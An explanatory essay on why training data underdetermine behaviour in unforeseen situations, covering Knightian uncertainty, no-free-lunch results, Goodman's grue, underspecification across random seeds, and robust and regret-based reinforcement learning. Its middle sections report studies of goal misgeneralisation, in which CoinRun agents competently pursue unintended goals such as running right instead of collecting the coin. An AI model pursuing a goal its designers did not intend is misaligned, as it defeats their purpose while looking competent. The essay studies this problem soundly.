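# What should a learning agent do in situations nobody foresaw? The problem of specifying good out-of-distribution generalisation

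## What does it mean to want one generalisation rather than another?

In machine learning, a computer program derives a rule from a finite set of examples, rather than following one a person wrote. Its generalisation is how it behaves in cases that were not among those examples. If the new cases resemble the old ones, researchers can measure quite well how the program will perform. If they do not, the examples are compatible with many behaviours, and it is unclear which of them anyone should want. This question arises for self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads, robots in other people's kitchens and chatbots that users put to purposes no engineer planned. One hope is that a general principle fixed in advance could answer it, such as preferring the simplest rule or the rule that keeps separate things separate.

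A system's training distribution is the process that produces its training examples. Later cases are independent and identically distributed (IID) when the same process produces each of them independently of the others, and handling them well is generalisation within the distribution. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when that process would never, or almost never, produce it. The desired generalisation is whatever the designer or user would endorse in situations the training data do not cover.

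Much of the debate concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and it tries to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard mathematical description, the Markov decision process (MDP), as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward function and p the distribution of starting states. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. S and T already include everything that can happen to the agent, so an MDP describes a closed world, unlike an open world, which keeps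 producing new kinds of situation.

Many policies fit the same experience equally well, and a learner's inductive bias leads it to one of them. This bias may come from the network's architecture, the training procedure or a deliberate penalty on complicated solutions.

### The forager

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the field has largely overlooked robustness to a future nobody can foresee. In a slightly adapted version of one of their illustrations, a forager has learned from long experience which mushrooms in his wood are edible and which are deadly. He tells them apart by the size and thickness of the cap, which cleanly separate the edible kinds he knows from the deadly ones. If he eats an edible mushroom, he gains a meal. Eating a deadly one kills him. If he leaves a mushroom of either sort, he loses at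 most a meal. He then finds a kind he has never seen before, with a combination of cap size and thickness that he knows from edible kinds.

His old rule implies that he should eat the mushroom. A neural network trained on the same mushrooms would also give an answer, since it returns an output for any input. Lehman and colleagues think it is probably rational to leave the mushroom alone, because it is new and a mistake would be fatal. It may be an unfamiliar kind of mushroom even though its measurements look ordinary.

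We judge that he should leave the mushroom given what he knows at the time. If it later turns out to be delicious, he has lost a meal, but few people would say he chose badly. So "the behaviour we would endorse" has to mean the behaviour we would endorse given the agent's information. Otherwise the desired generalisation would be whatever happens to work out, and no agent could aim at that by following a principle.

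### Risk, uncertainty, and whose ignorance it is

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight restricted the word *risk* to measurable uncertainty, where the possibilities are known and their probabilities are given or can be estimated. Economists now use the term *Knightian uncertainty* for cases where nobody can attach a well-founded probability, though some, including Milton Friedman, have denied that such cases exist. Lehman and colleagues place both in a grid of knowns and unknowns, shown in the table below with examples from the forager's wood.

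| | Knowns | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Known knowns, or certainty: this familiar kind is always edible | Known unknowns, or risk: one in fifty of this familiar kind is bad, and he knows the rate |
| **Unknown** | Unknown knowns, or implicit knowledge: he passes over spoiled mushrooms without being able to say how he recognises them | Unknown unknowns, or Knightian uncertainty: a kind that nothing in his experience prepared him for |

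On their account, machine learning does well with certainty and risk but struggles in the bottom right-hand cell. That cell combines Knightian uncertainty with unknown unknowns, but the first can occur without the second. A forager who thinks a strange mushroom might be poisonous, but can't put a sound probability on it, faces Knightian uncertainty without an unknown unknown. Suppose instead that the mushroom is harmless eaten alone but poisonous with wine, and that he has never heard of such a thing. That possibility is an unknown unknown for him. The difference affects what a designer can do, because an agent can be cautious about a specific danger without knowing its probability, but only if it has conceived of that danger.

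What counts as unknown also depends on who encounters it. Lehman and colleagues mention several ways the strange mushroom might turn up: the agent's knowledge of existing varieties was incomplete, the agent has moved to a slightly different ecosystem, or a new variety has evolved or been bred. A mushroom from the next valley is new to the forager but familiar to the people who live there, while a newly bred one may be new to everyone.

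François Chollet made this distinction central to his 2019 account of machine intelligence, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, keeps it in its definition of artificial general intelligence. The system must adapt to problems that it has not seen and that its developers did not anticipate. The developers' foresight matters because they can supply the answer to a problem they expect, through built-in knowledge or enough training data, and the resulting skill is then little evidence of the system's own ability to generalise.

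By that standard, one of the best-known examples in the debate is mild. Lehman and colleagues doubt that a driving policy trained only in the United States would work in Britain without further training. They may be right, but the situation is new only to the policy. Engineers know that the British drive on the left, and anyone could write down the desired behaviour today. The training data doesn't cover it. The case is harder when the developer didn't foresee the situation either, because the desired behaviour then has to come from something more general than a list of anticipated situations.

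### The claim, and what stands behind it

Lehman and colleagues address that harder case when discussing the usual assumption that an agent's training and deployment environments are the same. They write that, when out-of-distribution extrapolation is considered in the abstract, it is "hard to characterize the flavor of generalization that is desired from first principles", at least "without a notion of a larger world evolving in time that generates new situations". They accept that heuristics such as simple neural networks and disentangled representations may often be useful, but find it unclear that any one heuristic, or any combination, is appropriate everywhere. They also doubt that humans have yet found ideal principles for dealing with open-world uncertainty.

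The claim is worded cautiously, with "hard" rather than "impossible" and "unclear" rather than "false". The part about heuristics can be supported by finding one situation in which each candidate misleads, which is a low standard. It would be more useful to know how often the heuristics mislead and whether one can tell beforehand where they will.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "from first principles" means. Before the new mushroom existed, anyone could have said that foragers should leave what they do not recognise when a mistake may kill them and a refusal means missing one meal. If that rule counts as a first principle, the claim looks wrong about the example its proponents chose. So the phrase has to exclude the rule, presumably because the rule assumes that some mushrooms kill and that hunger can wait. The same rule would be bad advice for a doctor facing a disease new to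 medicine, where doing nothing may kill the patient. For the claim to be true, then, a first principle must draw on the training data, logic and mathematics, and not on knowledge of the domain or of what is at stake in it. The words "in the abstract" favour this reading. But read this way, the claim is no objection to anyone who is content with principles that hold for foraging, or for driving.

Lehman and colleagues attribute the difficulty to problem statements that leave out the process by which new situations arise. They suggest that biological evolution or human practice may offer inspiration, and that "perhaps" more of the passage of time could be brought inside the mathematics. They do not promise that including this process would make the desired behaviour easy to derive, and near the end of the paper they consider the possibility that this sort of robustness cannot be precisely formalised.

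These sentences cite the survey by Kirk and colleagues for the difficulty and again for the usefulness of heuristics, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) for simplicity, and *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) for disentanglement. Some of these works support the claims they are cited for better than others.

In their survey, Kirk and colleagues study the zero-shot setting, in which the policy gets no further training in its new environment. They call improving generalisation without added assumptions "inherently underspecified". They suspect, but do not prove, that some analogue of the "no free lunch" theorem applies, so that a method that helps in some settings harms in others. They do observe that one can easily construct families of environments in which generalising is impossible without strong knowledge of the new ones.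 They recommend stating one's assumptions, for instance that training and test environments come from one distribution, or that the state of the world splits into independent factors. They do not require a model of how the world changes over time. Lehman and colleagues add that requirement, and elsewhere criticise the zero-shot formalism for omitting it.

The evidence on simplicity is less relevant. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates from random seeds, then trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new ones. After training on 500 levels, agents with a particular convolutional network (the IMPALA design) solved about 99% of those levels and 80% of new ones. Standard restraints on the network, including a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) and randomly switching off units during training (dropout), narrowed the gap.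 Kirk and colleagues treat these results as evidence about simplicity because, they argue, such restraints push a network towards simpler solutions. But "simple" here can't mean "small", since in the same study a plainer three-layer network reached only 71% on new levels, and a deeper and wider version of the IMPALA design did better than the original. The larger limitation is that the training and test levels came from the same generator, so the experiment measured generalisation within the distribution and has no direct bearing on a mushroom from outside it.

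Higgins and colleagues did change the distribution. Their agent, DARLA, learns a disentangled representation, which is an internal encoding in which separate parts track separate factors of variation in the world. In their hypothetical example, an agent should pick up oranges and avoid apples. It trains with oranges in blue rooms and apples in red ones, and then the rooms are swapped. If the agent has encoded the fruit separately from the room, its policy can ignore the room; otherwise the policy does not carry over. DARLA transferred better than the baselines in their tests. But they assume that all the environments share one underlying set of factors, that the agent's early visual experience includes enough variety in those factors, and that the new environment rewards much the same things as the old, so that the agent should still pick up oranges after the swap.

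### Wanting, getting and checking

The experiments on CoinRun and DARLA test whether a learner will produce behaviour that their designers had already chosen: reaching the coin in CoinRun and taking the orange in DARLA. They could not have shown which behaviour to want. That is a separate question, and so is whether anyone can check the behaviour.

Which generalisation people want depends on their values and information, and measuring networks does not reveal it. Still, some choices are better than others. Lehman and colleagues argue that some policies are plainly more fragile than others, against the sceptical view that no policy is more reasonable than another in a truly unforeseen situation. An aeroplane with exactly enough fuel for its planned route does slightly better on ordinary days, but one with fuel to spare has more options when something unexpected happens, and people can prefer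 it without knowing what that will be.

The central claim is about stating the wanted behaviour. Whether a learner will produce that behaviour is a separate question, which depends on its inductive bias and its data, so its success or failure is only weak evidence about the claim. A driving policy that fails in Britain fails by a standard anyone could have written down. A network may also behave admirably in a strange situation even though no one could have stated beforehand what admirable behaviour there would be.

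It is also hard to check how an agent generalises. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the policy's expected return in the training environments minus its expected return in the test environments. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, so the gap is of little use without the test performance. Good test performance can also mislead. In every CoinRun level the coin is at the far right, so an agent that has learned to seek coins and one that has learned to run right would score about equally well on old and new levels. A designer who thinks of this can fix the test by moving the coin. Lehman and colleagues concede that measuring robustness to situations nobody has thought of seems paradoxical. The forager's teacher can test him on every mushroom in the wood and in the book, but not on a kind that someone will breed next year.

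## Why do the training data not settle how to behave in a new situation?

Suppose the mushrooms in a wood differ in only three ways: whether the stem has a ring, whether the cap has spots and whether the flesh smells of aniseed. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds. A forager has learned about four of them, and in those four the stem has a ring exactly when the cap has spots.

| Ring | Spots | Smell | What he knows | If only the ring matters | If only the spots matter |
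|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | edible | edible | edible |
| no | no | yes | edible | edible | edible |
| yes | yes | no | deadly | deadly | deadly |
| yes | yes | yes | deadly | deadly | deadly |
| yes | no | no | unknown | deadly | edible |
| yes | no | yes | unknown | deadly | edible |
| no | yes | no | unknown | edible | deadly |
| no | yes | yes | unknown | edible | deadly |

Each of the four unknown kinds could be edible or deadly, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to complete the table, all consistent with everything he has learned. The last two columns show two of them. Both are sensible rules, but they disagree about all four unknown kinds.

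For any one unknown kind, eight of the sixteen completions make it edible and eight make it deadly, so he is right in eight whatever he guesses. If he guesses on all four kinds, he gets all four right in one completion, three right in four completions, two in six, one in four and none in one. The average is two out of four, or 50%, whether he is careful or careless. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a smaller example with eight possible truths, in which every learner is entirely right in one case, entirely wrong in another, and wrong half the time on average.

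*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs whose labels the learner has seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign any given label to any given unseen input. More data therefore reduces the number of functions that fit, but equal numbers of the remaining functions still assign each possible label to any unseen input.

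Collecting data from more environments need not solve the problem, as *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves. If two rules agree on every environment so far, a learner receives the same data whichever is true, so it returns the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one. When there are infinitely many inputs and at least three candidate rules, one can always construct a sequence of environments, of any finite length, that leaves the ambiguity unresolved.

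### The theorem and its average

The best-known result of this kind is the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from labelled examples. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners by their error on inputs outside the training set. Let F be the set of all possible target functions, and let err(A, f) be the expected error of learner A on unseen inputs when f is the true function. If every wrong answer costs the same, the uniform average

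(1/|F|) Σ err(A, f), summed over every f in F,

has the same value for every learner A. With two labels that value is one half.

The theorem applies even to learners that seem absurd. In cross-validation, an engineer holds back part of the data, tests several learning methods on it and keeps the method with the fewest errors. Wolpert's "anti-cross-validation" keeps the method with the most errors. The two procedures do equally well on unseen inputs when their performance is averaged uniformly over all possible targets.

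The No Free Lunch theorems measure performance only on unseen inputs by design. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that this excludes a learner's ability to reproduce its training set, which could otherwise make the results misleading. Critics reply that this makes the theorems less relevant to ordinary machine learning, where test cases come from the same process as the training cases and often overlap with them. This objection is weaker out of distribution, where there is little or no overlap.

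The assumption that all mistakes are equally bad matters more for the forager. Suppose that eating a deadly mushroom is as bad as missing a hundred meals, while leaving an edible one means missing a single meal. Averaged over the sixteen completions, he loses 2 meals if he leaves all four unknown kinds and the equivalent of 200 if he eats them all. So he has a reason for caution even if he knows nothing about the new kinds, but that reason comes from the stakes rather than from the mushrooms he has already seen. Wolpert also notes that learners can differ in advance under other measures of error, such as squared error. If the labels are 0 and 1, guessing either label has an average squared error of ½ over all targets, while answering ½ always has an error of ¼.

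Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, challenge the other assumption, the uniform average. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that produces the data. Almost all possible datasets are patternless, since at most about one string of bits in half a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A uniform average is therefore almost entirely over noise, and nobody can learn from noise. Real data have more structure. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and for most datasets the compressed labels were much shorter than a plain listing.

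Goldblum and colleagues also found that one kind of learner could exploit this structure in very different fields. They took tables of data on, for example, airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the images. The network predicted well, even though convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, and neighbouring columns in a table have no such relation. They conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about which inductive biases to build into a model.

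This is a good answer to anyone who cites the theorem to show that general-purpose learning can't work. It does much less for out-of-distribution cases. One of the guarantees they use has the form

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R̂(h) is the error of the learned rule h on n training examples, K(h) is its complexity, and R(h) is its expected error on further examples from the same source. If the source changes, the inequality gives no information about the new error. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the problems that the theorems describe from a model's failures on out-of-distribution inputs.

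Even if the forager's wood is so orderly that smell never matters, he still cannot tell which of the unknown kinds of mushroom are edible. Only four of the sixteen completions of his table ignore smell: a mushroom is deadly if it has a ring, if it has spots, if it has both, or if it has either. All four are short rules of the kind we expect nature to follow, but for each unknown kind, two imply "edible" and two imply "deadly". A preference for simple rules could help him only if it favoured some of these four over others.

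### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar difficulty with a different argument, the "new riddle of induction", in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The argument starts from an invented colour word. Let t be some future moment, say the end of this year.

1. An object is *grue* if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue.
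2. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Since all those examinations took place before t, every one of these emeralds is also grue.
3. "All emeralds are grue" therefore has as many favourable instances as "all emeralds are green", and as few exceptions.
4. The two generalisations conflict about an emerald that a miner first digs up after t. If all emeralds are green, it will be green; if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.
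5. So if favourable instances were all that supported a generalisation, we would have as much reason to expect a blue emerald as a green one.

No emerald has to change colour for this to work. The riddle concerns stones that nobody has seen yet.

Whether "grue" looks more artificial than "green" depends on the language one starts from. "Grue" may seem like a trick word because its definition mentions a date, while "green" simply describes a colour. Goodman answered this objection with a companion word, "bleen". An object is bleen if someone observes it before t and it is blue, or if nobody observes it before t and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

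Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, he thought we should rely on the one whose terms have the longer record of being used to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. People have often used "green" this way, but never "grue". This describes fairly well what people do, but it is less clear whether it justifies what they do, since how people have used words in the past has no obvious bearing on the colour of emeralds nobody has seen.

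Entrenchment gives the forager little help in choosing between "has a ring" and "has spots", because people have used both descriptions for centuries. Goodman let a new term inherit some entrenchment from a broader, established one, so the forager might apply what people say about a family of mushrooms to a new member. But he must already know which family the mushroom belongs to, and that may be what he is trying to find out.

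Sometimes the rule that looks artificial is the one we want. American driving data fit "keep to the right" and "keep to the right in America and to the left in Britain" equally well. The second rule has the same form as grue, with a border in place of the date, and nobody who had seen only American roads would find it the natural continuation. Yet it is the correct rule, and no principle for choosing between the two from American data alone would show that.

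Ebtekar and colleagues argue that even a long record of past problems cannot show which ways of extending rules tend to succeed. They apply their counting argument again, treating each past problem as one example and the next problem as the unseen case. The past problems are compatible with every possible next problem, and equally many continuations of the record lead to each. A learner can therefore learn a preference from experience only if it already has a preference about how to learn from experience.

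Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. An infinite population of creatures contains every possible function from questions to answers in equal numbers. Each day brings one question, and the creatures that answer it wrongly die. Those that survive three days have answered three questions correctly, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Selection removes the creatures that fail each question, but it can't prepare the rest for the next one unless some functions were more common than others in the original population. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of real populations, because simple arrangements of molecules compute some functions far more readily than others. Evolution's record, which Lehman and colleagues hold up as an example to machine learning, thus depends partly on the population it started with.

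### Fifty networks with the same score

Although many extensions are possible, a particular kind of network might always learn the same one. The ambiguity would then be harmless if that extension were acceptable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether this happens. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

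D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from the case counts. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to the same early data with peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting program reached different fits depending on the value of D at which it started. Epidemiologists choose between such fits using other knowledge, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

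The main experiments used much larger networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and other chance elements of training. On held-out ImageNet photographs the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

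They also compared the copies on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Part of that rise is expected, because average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26% and models that are often wrong can give many different wrong answers. But disagreement also rose, from 6% to 25%, between copies of a larger model that was pre-trained on far more images and was right about half the time on ObjectNet.

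The right answers in these tests were clear, since a pixelated picture of a dog still shows a dog. But a good score on held-out data did not guarantee that a network would give those answers, even among networks with the same architecture, training data and training method.

Later work has found the same pattern in other systems. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that changing the initial weights or the order of the training examples left accuracy within the distribution unchanged, but could shift out-of-distribution behaviour by more than 90%. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech-recognition models that differed only in their seeds. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection they had not trained on. With a larger model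 and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that, in medical imaging, establishing that one model is better than another takes stronger evidence once differences between seeds are taken into account.

### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that remained skilful in a new situation but used their skill for something the designers did not want. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which differs from a simple failure such as a network misreading a blurred photograph. Their main example uses CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues had used to study generalisation to new levels.

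The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

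"Run to the end" was ambiguous as well. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The training levels were consistent with three different goals: getting the coin, which the designers wanted; moving right, which the actor had learned; and reaching the wall, which the critic had learned to value.

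This is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how an AI system can draw the wrong lesson from its training. An agent's score can overstate how well it learned to seek the coin, though. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way did not seek out the moved coin but still collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at staying alive on the way to the right.

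"Get the coin" was the desired reading because the designers had written a program that rewarded the agent for touching the coin, wherever it was. In this sense they had settled the desired behaviour before the test began. But the agent received only images and rewards, and in every training level the reward arrived when it reached the coin at the end. A program that rewarded reaching the end would have produced the same images and rewards. The same training data could have come from a simulated fire drill, with a round yellow sign beside the exit. The designers would then have wanted the agent to run past a misplaced sign and leave the building.

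A human player would probably go for the coin, using knowledge that was not in the training levels. People know from money and other games that coins are for collecting, and the name of the game is a further hint.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, even the reward program does little to settle which behaviour is right. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. They call this misgeneralisation only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Training had rewarded an object that was both yellow and a line, so either choice continues that pattern, and neither is wrong until somebody decides what the agent is for.

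*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal-environment ambiguity as a situation in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. The outcome also depends on the learner's inductive bias, and sometimes a little variety in the data is enough for that bias to lead the learner to the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins in any position. They did not learn the rule "seek the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise run right", although it also fitted their training data.

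That result is encouraging because the training levels did not have to include every position used in the test. But in a maze where an agent had to find a piece of cheese, the agent kept relying on location until Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position across quite a large region in one corner. In both games, the researchers varied the position because they already suspected that the agent might wrongly learn to rely on it.

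*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to make better use of rare levels that distinguish two goals. Ordinary training aims for a high average reward. If only one level in ten thousand has the coin away from the end, an agent that always runs right loses almost nothing on average, so training may not correct it. The alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the difference between the best reward available in a level and the reward the agent obtains. An agent that misses displaced coins then does badly on the training objective, however rare those levels are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary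 training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest expected regret.

The protection covers only the levels included in the regret calculation. If the coin is at the end of every one of those levels, an agent that runs to the right has zero regret in all of them.

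## Can a designer write down in advance how the world may differ?

Varying the coin's position in training helped the CoinRun agents, but only because someone had thought to do it. So perhaps designers should write down before training how new situations may differ from old ones. They can list the variations, set limits on them, or assign a probability to everything that might happen. Each method works in some settings, but each needs knowledge that the training data do not contain.

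### Listing the variations

Kirk and colleagues describe a list of variations as a contextual Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a context to the ordinary MDP: a parameter that fixes which version of the environment the agent faces in one episode, such as a single attempt at a level. Formally, a CMDP is a tuple

(S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c)).

A, R and T are still the actions, rewards and transition probabilities, but rewards and transitions can now depend on the context. S′ is the set of underlying states. C is the set of contexts, p(c) is the probability of context c, and p(s′|c) is the probability of starting in state s′ in that context. O is the set of possible observations, and the function φ determines which one the agent receives, so the agent may or may not see the context. The context stays fixed until the episode ends.

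In one example, the task is to diagnose and treat patients. Each patient is a context, because patients respond differently to the same treatment. For a self-driving car, the context includes the weather, time of day, location and destination.

The designer then chooses two subsets of C, the training contexts C_train and the test contexts C_test. Let V(π, X) be the expected return of policy π when the contexts come from the set X. The agent learns only from C_train, and the zero-shot objective is to maximise V(π, C_test). The generalisation gap is V(π, C_train) − V(π, C_test). Since C_test is part of C, the designer can pose the problem this way only if C already includes the test situations. For a car that trains in America and then drives in Britain, C needs a parameter for which side of the road cars drive on.

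The usual example is Procgen, a set of 16 video games that includes CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure generalisation. The context is the random seed that determines a level. In the easy version, researchers train an agent on 200 levels, then test it on levels from the full range of seeds. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

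Even closing the gap would not have revealed the problem with the coin, because adding seeds does not produce levels that the generator cannot make. Kirk and colleagues also point out that testing only on generated levels limits the precision of the research, and they recommend adding factors the experimenter can control. The coin's position can be one such factor, but only if the experimenter thinks to vary it.

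A CMDP lets the designer state what they know, but it is of little use without that knowledge. Kirk and colleagues consider it almost certainly impossible to prove any guarantee about learning from the structure of a CMDP alone. They do not prove this, but the earlier argument about two rules that agree on all the data applies here too. Suppose two CMDPs are identical in every training context and differ only in which of two buttons gives a reward in the test context. Training produces the same policy in both, so in at least one of them that policy does no better than chance on the test. Any guarantee of doing better than chance therefore has to rule out one of the two CMDPs.

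A further assumption makes guarantees possible. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions could have led to it during training. A policy that is optimal from every reachable state is also optimal in any test that starts from one. They trained agents to find a goal in small worlds of four rooms. A new starting position in a familiar layout is reachable, but a new layout is not, since the agent cannot move the walls. Agents that explored more in training did better in both kinds of test, although the proof covers only the reachable one. A designer can rely on the proof only if they know that the agent will always start from a state it could have reached in training.

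In meta-learning, an agent practises on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. It tries to maximise its average return over a distribution of tasks, taking into account what it learns during each one. This seems to leave the designer less to specify, but Lehman and colleagues argue that it only moves the closed world to the level of tasks. Even when a situation is new to the agent, its task comes from a fixed distribution that the researcher has to specify.

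Suppose the forager trains in hundreds of woods. In each wood, either a ring, spots or a smell of aniseed marks the deadly mushrooms, and a local shows him a few examples. If he learns perfectly from this training, he uses the examples to work out which mark matters and then applies the rule he already knows for it. Then he enters a wood where any mushroom turns deadly after a frost. None of his three rules works there, and his training never rewarded him for thinking of a fourth rule.

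Lehman and colleagues call their own version of this story a caricature. It describes the least a network must learn to meet the training objective, and a real network might acquire more general ways of learning than its training tasks required. But the designer cannot count on that just because the method is described as "learning to learn".

### Setting limits

A designer who cannot list every variation may still know roughly how large the variations will be. In a bounded-parameter MDP, the designer gives a range for each transition probability and reward instead of an exact number. One can then look for a robust policy, which has the highest expected return in the worst case that the ranges allow. If U is the set of permitted environments, the robust policy solves

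max over π of min over u in U of V(π, u).

For example, a robot can reach its charger along a ledge or by a longer path. It earns 3 by taking the long path. On the ledge, it earns 10 if it keeps its footing and loses 40 if it slips. If the chance of slipping is 10%, the ledge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average, so the robot should take it. If the designer knows only that the chance lies between 5% and 20%, the ledge could be worth anywhere from 0 to 7.5 on average, so the robust choice is the long path.

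Suppose that a dog that chases robots moves in beside the long path. No range for the chance of slipping on the ledge can represent the dog. The designer could also allow for falls on the long path, but a robot trained this way would learn to avoid the path or put up with the falls, not to wait until the dog is asleep. Lehman and colleagues object that most work on robust reinforcement learning implicitly assumes that adding noise to the numbers will prepare an agent for a new type of actor.

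One of their examples from driving is a trailer carrying traffic lights, which human drivers recognise as harmless. A simulator might vary the brightness, height and timing of the lights at every junction and never produce the trailer. If its programmers had let any object be carried by any vehicle, the trailer would have been one more setting. So whether a change is one of quantity or of kind depends partly on the parameters the designer chose.

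Once the parameters are fixed, the designer still needs a rule for weighing their possible values. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, match three training methods to three classical rules for decisions under ignorance:

- Domain randomisation draws the parameters at random for each episode and trains for a good average. This corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all the possibilities as equally likely.
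- Minimax adversarial training chooses the parameters that hurt the agent most. This corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst payoff.
- Training against the largest regret, the shortfall from the best payoff available, corresponds to Leonard Savage's minimax-regret rule.

The rules can disagree even in a tiny problem. In the table below, a delivery robot does not know whether a corridor is blocked.

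| Policy | Corridor clear | Corridor blocked | Average | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush through the corridor | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Go round outside | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Try the corridor, leaving time to turn back | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 3 |

Rushing has the highest average payoff, going outside has the highest minimum payoff, and leaving time to turn back has the smallest maximum regret. None of these rules accounts for a column missing from the table. Suppose the corridor is clear but the outside path is flooded, so that the three policies earn 12, 0 and 9. Adding this column lowers the minimum payoff of going outside to 0, and the maximin rule now selects the policy that leaves time to turn back.

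Dennis and colleagues turned minimax regret into a training method called PAIRED. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Training then repeats these steps:

1. One network, the adversary, sets the parameters and so builds a maze.
2. The agent that the developer wants to train, the protagonist, attempts the maze several times. So does a second agent, the antagonist.
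3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Walling off the goal would earn the adversary nothing, because both agents would fail and the difference between their rewards would be zero. It would work if the adversary were rewarded only for making the protagonist fail. If faster solutions also earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

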